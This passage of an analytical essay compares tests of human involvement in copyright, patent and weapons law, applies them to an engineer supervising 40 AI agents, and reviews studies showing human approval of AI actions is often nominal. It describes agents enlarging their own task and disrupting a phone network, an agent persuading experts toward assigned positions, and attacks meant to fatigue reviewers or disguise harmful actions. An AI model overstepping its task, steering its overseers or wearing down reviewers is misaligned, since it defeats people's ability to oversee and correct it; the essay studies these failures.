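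Access is a harder problem because the December draft had no system of inspections. It left each state to conduct its own legal reviews and investigate incidents, and only encouraged states to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey declared that nothing in the September report requires anyone to share source code or training data. Without the code, an outsider could hardly tell whether a weapon could rewrite its own mission parameters.

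Records would be especially useful after something went wrong. If the munition hit a television van, a log of what its sensors detected and how it classified the van could show whether the commander had set the wrong limits or the software had ignored the right ones. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the sessions in Geneva, told 한겨레21 that the cuts had weakened the basis for tracing what went wrong in an accident. An army can still choose to keep such logs, but the September report doesn't require it to keep them or show them to anyone.

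## The tests compared and applied to one AI agent's work

A munition's log could help to explain why it hit a television van. Similar records help to show that a person made the creative choices in a copyright dispute or had the idea in a patent dispute. But the three tests of human involvement differ in what they are for, when they apply and who has to prove what. The table uses the American rules for copyright and patents. For weapons, it combines existing law with the control measures that governments have discussed in Geneva.

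| | Copyright | Patents | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To encourage new works | To encourage new inventions | To protect people from unlawful attacks |
| What the test covers | The expression in a finished work | The idea behind each claim | The attack |
| When it applies | Once the work exists | When somebody applies for a patent or challenges one, looking back to the conception | Before and during the attack, and again if something goes wrong |
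| What the person must know or foresee | The features they say they determined | Every feature of the invention, but not whether it will work | The likely effects, well enough to limit them |
| Who must prove it | The applicant at first, then whoever disputes the registration | Usually whoever challenges the patent | Each state reviews its own weapons |
| What follows from failure | Anyone may copy the parts the machine made | No valid patent, so anyone may use the invention | People may die, and the attack may be unlawful |

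The tests differ in timing mostly because they differ in purpose. Someone who has done too little to be an author can often do more work and apply again without the delay harming anyone, but a commander who has thought too little about a target can't correct that after the missile lands.

Copyright can also cover part of a work, and a company may keep some patent claims while losing others. Weapons law does not recognize this kind of partial success, because a commander who carefully assessed three strikes out of four is still responsible for the fourth.

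Weapons law has the highest stakes of the three fields but the weakest system of proof, because no outside body checks a state's review of its own weapons. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* argues that meaningful human control is not yet a clear and enforceable standard.

Lack of control over a weapon also has no definite legal consequence of its own. In January 2026 Human Rights Watch complained that the UN draft called for human judgement and control without making clear that a weapon lacking them was prohibited. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the instrument that states agreed in November to "elaborate" has no settled legal status either. A state that ignores the proposed measures may still break the older rules on distinction or proportionality, but somebody would have to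 show that separately.

### Contribution without control, and control without contribution

The painter of a commissioned portrait is its author, even though the patron has a good deal of control over what gets painted and whether it gets finished. The patron can choose the sitter, demand changes and stop paying.

Inventors can be in the opposite position. Suppose a chemist leaves a flask on a heater overnight by mistake and finds a useful new plastic in it in the morning. The chemist didn't control the reaction, but can still be the inventor by working out what the plastic is and how to make it again. Patent law is stricter about plants. According to the USPTO, which follows a 2012 Federal Circuit ruling, the inventor of a plant must have helped create it, as well as recognizing that it was unique and reproducing it. Someone who only finds a remarkable tree and grows copies can't patent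 it. This rule comes from the separate provision on plant patents, so it doesn't settle the chemist's case, but it means recognition isn't always enough even in patent law.

A commander can control a missile without having designed any of it. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares this to archery. An expert archer has meaningful control over a shot by setting it up competently, sensing the changing wind and firing during a lull. The archer needn't have made the bow or be able to call the arrow back, but must know enough at the moment of release to determine where the arrow goes. This is a good model for a missile that flies for a minute, but a worse one for a machine that works alone for ten hours, because conditions have much longer to change.

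Little scholarship compares the three fields directly. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) comes closest. It applies the idea of meaningful human control, taken from the weapons debate, to art made with AI. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgement and reasons shaped the work as it developed, not on how many steps they carried out. Cao sees the purpose of control in art as preserving the creator's agency and claim to authorship, rather than ensuring safety or accountability. Cao accepts that what meaningful human control requires depends on its purpose, so using the phrase in both fields doesn't mean applying the same standard.

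Cao also discusses a finding by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that people who use AI get blamed for harmful output more readily than they get full credit for good output. Cao thinks users are "losing on both sides" and wants a clearer standard of authorship to prevent it. But this asymmetry is less unfair than it looks. It is reasonable to blame a user who publishes a false accusation written by a chatbot, because the user controlled the decision to publish. Credit for a good essay depends on what the user contributed, which may be very little. Users would have a better complaint if people blamed them for something they couldn't have prevented.

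Research by Formosa and colleagues, which Cao cites, found that people attribute both less authorship and less responsibility to a creator who had more outside help. Under the law of war, by contrast, a commander who delegates more to a machine is no less responsible.

*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) covers authorship, inventorship and liability for accidents together, but not weapons. Mukherjee and Chang imagine two researchers who ask an AI agent to analyse "climate policy efficacy". One gets a report built around economic modelling and the other gets one about political feasibility, because the agent happened to find different journals. Each researcher then makes further requests in response to what the agent wrote, and the agent acts on those requests. Mukherjee and Chang argue that in many cases nobody can then tell whether a given element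 of the work came from the person or the machine. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent, only out of practical necessity.

That seems too pessimistic about agents that keep complete logs, which can at least show who wrote a sentence first. It is more convincing about ideas, because a log can't show whether the user would have thought of something without the agent's last reply. The argument applies only to contribution, since whether a person could have stopped the agent doesn't depend on whose idea anything was.

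### Foreseeing the result

The three tests all require a human being, and if they share anything else, the best candidate is foreseeability. A person who can foresee a result in some detail seems more involved in producing it than someone who is surprised by it.

Foreseeability matters most for weapons. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) argued that the UN draft's clauses on foreseeable effects and predictable weapons, which states later dropped, only put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

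In copyright, foreseeability is only evidence of authorship. The stray human hand in the Copyright Office's cat picture suggests that the person who wrote the prompt didn't determine how the picture looked. But fixing the image generator's starting noise makes a picture predictable without making the user its author, and Jackson Pollock was the author of his paintings even though he couldn't foresee every drip.

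Artists may also keep a surprise. Cao makes this central to authorship. The existing theory of meaningful human control requires a system to respond to human reasons, but a creator may discover those reasons only after seeing an output they didn't expect. Cao therefore sets four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The creator reflects on those changes instead of drifting towards whatever the system offers.
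- The new reasons affect what happens next, and don't merely justify a result after the fact.
- The creator can reject the system's direction and start one that it didn't propose.

This is a sensible account of how a lot of people make things, though Cao doesn't think it is enough for authorship. It would be a terrible standard for weapons, because a commander must have a reason for hitting a target before the munition hits it.

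Patent law departs further from the pattern. An inventor needn't foresee that the invention will work, as the AZT case showed, and the chemist with the flask didn't foresee the plastic at all. Correctly predicting what a molecule will do doesn't count as conceiving it, because an inventor has to know what the thing is. A commander, by contrast, has to know what the weapon will do but may have little idea how it works.

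So the tests don't all require foreseeability, but they do share a weaker requirement that somebody know something specific about the result and not merely want it. The tests differ in what that person must know and how late they may learn it.

### One engineer and 40 agents

Suppose an engineer at a rural mobile phone company starts 40 AI agents at eight in the morning and lets them run for ten hours. The engineer's one page of instructions tells them to write a 60-page repair manual for field technicians, design a new antenna for masts in narrow valleys, and reduce the number of dropped calls on the company's live network of 300 masts. They must refer anything that looks risky to the engineer, who can stop them all with one command.

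By 6 p.m. the agents have taken 1,200 consequential actions, meaning actions that other people will rely on or that change equipment in use. They have referred 60 of these to the engineer, who spent 30 seconds on each.

| | Actions | Referred | Engineer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 200 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Antenna | 400 | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Network | 600 | 40 | 20 minutes |
| Total | 1,200 | 60 | 30 minutes |

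The agents therefore took 95% of their actions without anyone looking at them first. They changed the live network once a minute on average, and the engineer saw one in fifteen of those changes.

### The manual

The engineer chose the readers, the length and the topics. In the Copyright Office's view, these choices are ideas, and the agents determined nearly all the expression. The ten referrals add little to the engineer's claim. In one, the agents asked whether to use photographs or drawings, and in another they offered two orders for the chapters. The engineer picked an option each time. Choosing between two chapter orders is at best a very weak basis for a copyright in the arrangement, and it gives the engineer no rights in the text.

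Cao's conditions lead to the same answer. The engineer never rejected the agents' approach or proposed a different one, and half a minute left little time to form a new reason. If the agents copied a paragraph from the instructions into the introduction, the engineer would be the author of that paragraph.

A rival could therefore reprint most of the manual in the United States. In Britain, the company might still claim copyright through whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the manual. The manual is equally useful to the technicians in either country.

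### The antenna

The engineer specified a frequency band, a range and a maximum size. The agents simulated thousands of shapes and chose a wire with seven bends. They sent the final design to the engineer, who looked at the drawing and approved it.

At six o'clock the engineer almost certainly hasn't conceived the antenna. The specification described a goal, which was what the antenna should do. Under the USPTO's guidance, conception depends on being able to describe the invention "with particularity", and someone who glanced at a drawing for 30 seconds probably couldn't give the angle of the fourth bend.

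But the engineer can study the design the next day and learn every length and angle before the company files a patent application. Whether this counts as conception is unsettled, as it is when a chemist picks a molecule from an AI-generated list. The engineer's case is, if anything, weaker, because the chemist had to discover which molecule worked, while the agents' simulations had already predicted how well the antenna would perform.

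The application would probably succeed anyway, since the patent office seldom questions who the inventor was. The risk is that a competitor later sues and obtains the agents' logs, which show that the seven bends first appeared in an agent's output.

### The network

Weapons law doesn't apply to a wrong setting on a phone mast, which isn't an attack, but it offers a useful analogy. In both cases, software decides what to act on and then acts, while the people it may harm, such as someone trying to call an ambulance, have no say. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is the most useful version to apply because it is more specific than the report that states adopted in September.

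The company does well on two of its measures, because one person is clearly responsible for the agents and can stop them. Stopping an agent late also helps more than stopping a weapon late. Engineers can restore most settings afterward, although that doesn't help someone who needed to make a call before then.

It does badly on the others. The engineer set only one of the draft's limits, a duration of ten hours, and let the agents make any kind of change, any number of times, on all 300 masts. No restriction keeps them away from the lines that serve hospitals and emergency services. Such a restriction would be the closest equivalent of the draft's defined perimeter. Nobody assessed beforehand what could happen if the agents chose the changes themselves, and nothing prevents them from enlarging their own task.

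For example, an agent writing the manual might notice that a setting on one mast doesn't match the official documentation. It tells the network agents, and they change the setting on 60 masts to match. The old value was deliberate, and calls start to drop.

The UN group had a similar problem in deciding what belongs to an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. According to EJIL: Talk!, this would have excluded a military weather station that only supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The September wording covers components merely "operating together" with the weapon. The older wording would exclude the manual-writing agent, like the weather station, but the newer one would make it part of the system that changed the masts. The newer wording fits the accident better, because limits on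 the network agents alone wouldn't have covered the agent that started it.

The company should also set limits for the group as a whole. Even a limit of 20 network changes per agent would allow 40 agents to make 800, more than the 600 they made in the example.

The 40 referrals about the network need separate consideration. Cao cites a distinction by Nguyen and colleagues between *causal control*, the technical ability to intervene, and *normative control*, which is intervention that is informed, justified and made by someone with the authority to do it. The engineer had causal control over every referred change because they could have refused it. Whether they had normative control depends partly on what appeared on the screen. The December draft calls for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", which would help here too. If the screen shows a request to apply "profile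 7 to sector group B", 30 seconds is hardly enough to find out what that means, but it might be plenty if the screen shows a warning that two villages may lose coverage for five minutes.

### Changing one fact at a time

The answers respond to different changes in the story.

| | Manual (US copyright) | Antenna (US patent) | Network (weapons measures, by analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Almost no protection | Doubtful | Fails most of the measures |
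| More review | Almost no protection | Slightly stronger, if the engineer learns or adds something | Better for the changes reviewed |
| Narrower limits on the network | No change | No change | Meets most of the measures |
| Later editing | Protection for the edited parts | Stronger for the altered version | No change |

Suppose first that the engineer spends all ten hours on review, without breaks, and nothing else changes. That is enough time to spend ten minutes on each of the 60 referrals or 30 seconds on each of the 1,200 actions.

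Neither helps the manual much, because someone who approves another's sentences more carefully still hasn't written them. Spending ten minutes on each antenna referral could help if the engineer used the time to work out why a shape performed badly and told the agents what to change. If the engineer only came to understand the agents' design sooner, the doubt about conception would remain.

The choice is harder for the network. Ten minutes is long enough to check what a change will affect, but the engineer would see only 40 of the 600, chosen by the agents. The correction on 60 masts might never reach the engineer, because it looked like a routine repair to the agents. Checking every action would prevent this, but few people could make a sound decision every 30 seconds for ten hours. Reviewing only the 40 is probably better if the company has tested how well the agents recognise risk.

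Now suppose the engineer reviews no more than before but narrows the limits. The agents may adjust only the power and tilt of the antennas on 20 masts, and may make at most 50 changes in total. They have no access to emergency lines, and no agent can alter these rules. If dropped calls rise above a set level, the system automatically restores the old settings. The engineer can now work out the worst case before the agents start, which the draft's measures were largely meant to ensure. If someone has also assessed that worst case, the company meets most of the measures without any more review.

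The choice of masts would still matter a good deal, because a single mast that is the only one in its valley can be a bigger risk than twenty whose coverage overlaps with their neighbours'. A limit on numbers therefore can't replace knowing what depends on each mast.

These limits are not a human contribution to the manual or the antenna, because they only restrict what the agents may touch. A limit on the content of the work can be a contribution. If the engineer had required a flat spiral antenna with three arms of specified lengths and left the agents to find the best wire thickness, the engineer would have conceived most of the antenna before the agents started. That instruction would both control the agents and contribute to the antenna's design.

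Finally, suppose the day's work goes as before, but the engineer edits the results over the following week. They rewrite 20 pages of the manual and reorder the chapters. The engineer would then have a copyright in the rewritten pages and probably in the new arrangement, while the other 40 pages would stay free to copy. The engineer also finds that the antenna performs badly in heavy rain, works out why and adds an eighth bend. That gives them a much better claim to have invented the eight-bend version, though their claim to the seven-bend version is as doubtful as before.

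The engineer restores the settings on the 60 masts the next morning. This is worth doing and may reduce the compensation the company has to pay, but it doesn't change how much control anyone had the day before, when the calls were failing.

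## Human involvement in name only: legal rules and experiments

The phone company's engineer was formally in charge of the 40 network changes that the agents referred to a human, but approving a request without understanding it may not have changed the outcome. *Nominal involvement* is the presence or approval of a person who does not affect the outcome.

Someone who approves every case may still be exercising judgment. An inspector who passes a hundred sound aeroplanes might still have grounded one with a cracked wing. Researchers have tested whether people's involvement is nominal by mixing bad cases in with good ones and seeing how they handle them. The results are mostly discouraging. European courts and legislators have been trying to write rules that nominal human involvement can't satisfy.

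### What a person needs to change an outcome

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, and an officer has to confirm the refusal. To influence the decision, the officer needs information, time, competence, authority and some willingness to disagree.

Information means the applicant's circumstances and the reasons for the recommendation, not just a score. People who supervise AI agents often lack the equivalent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

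Even people with good information can lack the time to review what AI agents do. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

The officer must also be able to recognise a bad refusal without the software's help, and have the authority to reverse it rather than just pass on a complaint. Willingness to disagree depends a good deal on how much trouble it causes the officer. If the officer has to write a page of justification to approve a loan the software opposed, but nothing to refuse it, most refusals will stand.

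Plenty of one of these doesn't make up for a lack of another. For example, an officer who has a whole afternoon but sees no reasons on the screen can't do much better than one in a hurry.

### Rules against token humans

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

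The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person, because a decision that a human takes part in may fall outside Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, under which a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines cover three of the officer's five needs fairly directly, though they don't specify how long a review should take.

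In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

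This approach is useful because nobody has to establish what the bank officer was thinking. It is also imprecise, because an officer who carefully checks good scores before following them looks, from outside, much like one who never checks. But the ruling does prevent two companies from each saying the other is responsible while neither explains the decision to the applicant.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the reviewers more directly in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers against Uber. The company had deactivated some drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers in person before deactivating their accounts. As in the Chinese copyright cases, the party relying on a human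 contribution lost because it couldn't document one.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act also permits more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, so British companies have less reason to pretend that a person decided.

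Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and border control. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the UN's draft on autonomous weapons also directed states to reduce. For some biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

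Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring and 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Parliament and the member states backed those dates in 2026, so the first duties now seem due in December 2027.

Article 14 lists more of what an overseer needs than the GDPR does, but sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard if it doesn't change what people do.

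### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell their own military's aircraft from an adversary's by features like the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could change their own. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

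When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that a lot makes them more discerning.

These percentages count every switch, though, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The task was also very hard for most participants. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, close to chance. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice, so some of the apparent bias may be a lack of competence. Participants with perfect practice scores switched about 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

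Participants in the experiment also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Most approval screens show the agent's proposal first, so the person approving it may never form a separate view.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the company set up a test with a harmful one.

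It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% blocked the command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

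Anthropic then gave the same commands to an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 89%. The published totals give the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the commands, six more than auto mode alone. On these figures, adding a human approver to the automated check raises the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, which makes the human's involvement close to nominal.

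However, the testers had little to lose, because they were working in an artificial environment rather than on their own projects. Real users might look more carefully when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, and auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans since August. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user, so a tired person is again reviewing actions when something may be wrong.

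Participants in another study did better at a similar task, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked to approve, or 40.3%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that one group was more careful. A separate group wrote rules for the agent in advance. In the first 94 usable responses, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving actions one at a time. Only 16 of those 94 people had written rules, but the main analysis, with more participants, gave a similar result.

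Many users no longer approve actions case by case. In August, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule approving certain commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that learns from a user's past clicks could therefore treat approvals given out of fatigue as consent.

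Attackers could exploit this too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Advice decided by a coin flip

The dangerous commands had a right answer, but much expert work involves choices that reasonable people would make differently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what caused what from data) each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, the experimenters flipped a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option,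 and the specialists didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's assigned preference on the recommendation itself made a smaller difference, about 17 percentage points, which may have been due to chance.

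Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

These results don't show that the specialists made mistakes, because both options were defensible each time, and some may have been persuaded by a good argument. The specialists also had enough competence and authority. But a different coin flip would usually have led them to choose differently, so their presence did little to determine which way the analysis went. This is a particular problem for any rule that relies on asking reviewers whether they made up their own minds, because many of them would sincerely say yes.

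Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) treats the trial as a warning about human oversight of AI-assisted work. The company studied its own agent and only 50 people, but the effect on the four decisions was far too large to be due to chance.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, drew a broader conclusion before most of these experiments. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe some kind of human oversight. The argument goes roughly like this:

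1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
3. So the policies don't protect the public from flawed algorithms.
4. But they do reassure the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt algorithms that they couldn't otherwise justify.

The fourth step is the most important. Green argues that such oversight is worse than useless because it makes a bad system look acceptable. It also shifts responsibility from the agency and the software's developer to the person at the screen. Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone", the term applied to the destroyer collision near Singapore, describes the same problem.

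In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing. COMPAS predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and the company that made it kept its method secret. The court accepted the scores partly because judges were free to disregard them. But it is hard for judges to know when to disregard a score if they can't find out how the program calculated it.

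Green would reverse the current order by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, before adopting the algorithm. The public would get to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because whether people "mostly can't" depends on the task and the people. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while participants in the overreach study stopped about 60% of the bad actions they saw. A reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors is worth having, as long as nobody assumes that everything the reviewer approves is safe. Green's proposal still holds, since it only requires the agency to measure how often reviewers catch errors before relying on them.

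### Better training and better screens

The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails because organisations do it badly, and that they could train reviewers, give them fewer and clearer decisions, and make it easier for them to disagree.

The best recent evidence about training comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets switched to its answer in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for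 differences like age and practice scores.

The cadets also considered how good the advice was likely to be, switching nearly twice as often when told that the teammate was well tested. The public switched almost equally often either way.

This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. West Point selects its students, the cadets volunteered for the survey, and they took it in 2025, three years after the public did. They also scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%, although adjusting for this didn't remove the difference. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge can be dangerous, a short course might make reviewers more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

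The cadets and the public both rejected correct recommendations in about 45% of trials. A reviewer who overrules a machine therefore doesn't necessarily improve the decision. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

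Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Plans are easier to understand than commands, and there are fewer of them to read. The higher rejection rate suggests that users are reading the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more dangers that way, because they may also reject plans for reasons of taste.

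According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's agent service has two kinds of review. Either the user confirms a proposed action, or the system hands control back to the user, who can change the details or add information before anything happens. The second kind is harder to do without thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools also show whether an action can be undone, and let users rule out a whole approach instead of refusing one action at a time.

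Kahn and colleagues cite research that suggests the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. A bank could copy the aircraft experiment by having its loan officers record a view before seeing the software's recommendation. That would take longer, and much of the software's appeal is that it saves time. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Even well-trained reviewers may therefore become less reliable as the software improves.

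### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths in all and cited grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

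Public information about AI's part in the strike comes from the press, much of it from one Bloomberg investigation. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates their claim, since they named AI as only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target.

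Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Bloomberg, because a program can work as intended and still recommend a school as a target if its data describes the building as something else.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, because American practice generally requires it, but he was giving his opinion rather than reporting the inquiry's result. Even if he is right, we would know only that a human formally made the decision.

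Whether that person's involvement was nominal depends on what they had to work with. If the press reports are correct, they most obviously lacked current information about the site. Even a careful officer might have approved the strike after looking at an old photograph, so this may not be a case of automation bias. The officer would have needed a newer photograph, or a warning that the one on the screen was old.

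Time may also have been short. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, though several teams may have worked at once and planners may have checked some targets long before. Maven also reduces the number of people involved. In earlier work with the system, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller staff costs less and works faster, but it includes fewer people who might know that a building is a school.

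Newsweek reports that officials spoke of ignored warnings. If so, someone was willing to disagree but lacked the authority to change the decision. The planners had a legal duty to verify the target, whatever software they used.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the strike. The UN talks in Geneva would barely have covered it, because a system that recommends targets for a person to approve seems to fall outside the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon. A human approver can therefore keep an attack out of the debate on autonomous weapons, much as a loan officer's involvement can keep a loan refusal outside Article 22.

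US Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reports. That could help if the software flags old images, a tedious task that computers can do easily. But there is little sign so far that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm, and reports that civilian harm increased when it was introduced. The timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

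The most useful evidence about Minab would be a record of what information the approving officer saw, how old that information was and how long the officer looked at it. The Pentagon hasn't published such a record, if it has one.

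## Whether these tests could serve as standards for overseeing AI agents

A record of what the approving officer saw would help investigators judge the Minab strike. But someone who is about to set an AI agent to work needs to know beforehand how much human involvement will be enough. Judges, patent examiners and diplomats have argued about that for years in their own fields, so a company might hope to borrow their tests. The case for borrowing them rests on four premises:

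1. The tests tell real human involvement from token involvement.
2. Whatever makes involvement real in those fields also makes oversight of an AI agent effective.
3. People can check it from records of the agent's work.
4. It still holds when agents work longer, faster and in greater numbers.

None of the three tests satisfies all four premises as it stands, but some of their parts do fairly well, especially the limits that diplomats drafted for weapons.

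### Questions a token approver can't answer

The three fields treat human involvement very differently, so together they may offer little guidance to someone supervising an AI agent. The US Copyright Office gave no weight to Jason Allen's 624 prompts but registered another picture after ten minutes of inpainting. The patent office usually accepts whatever name is on the form. The report that states adopted in Geneva calls for control and human judgment but sets no minimum for either.

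Part of the problem is weak enforcement, not the tests. Applying them properly means asking the person specific questions, such as which features of the picture they decided, what the molecule's structure is, or what else the weapon might hit within the hour. An approver who has clicked "yes" all day without reading couldn't answer similar questions about an agent's work.

However, people can prepare such answers afterwards or take them from the agent. The specialists whose analyses largely followed a coin flip still gave reasons for their choices, and most of them repeated the agent's. So the questions work best if someone asks them before the agent gives its reasons. On that condition, the first premise seems roughly right.

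### Earning a right and preventing a harm

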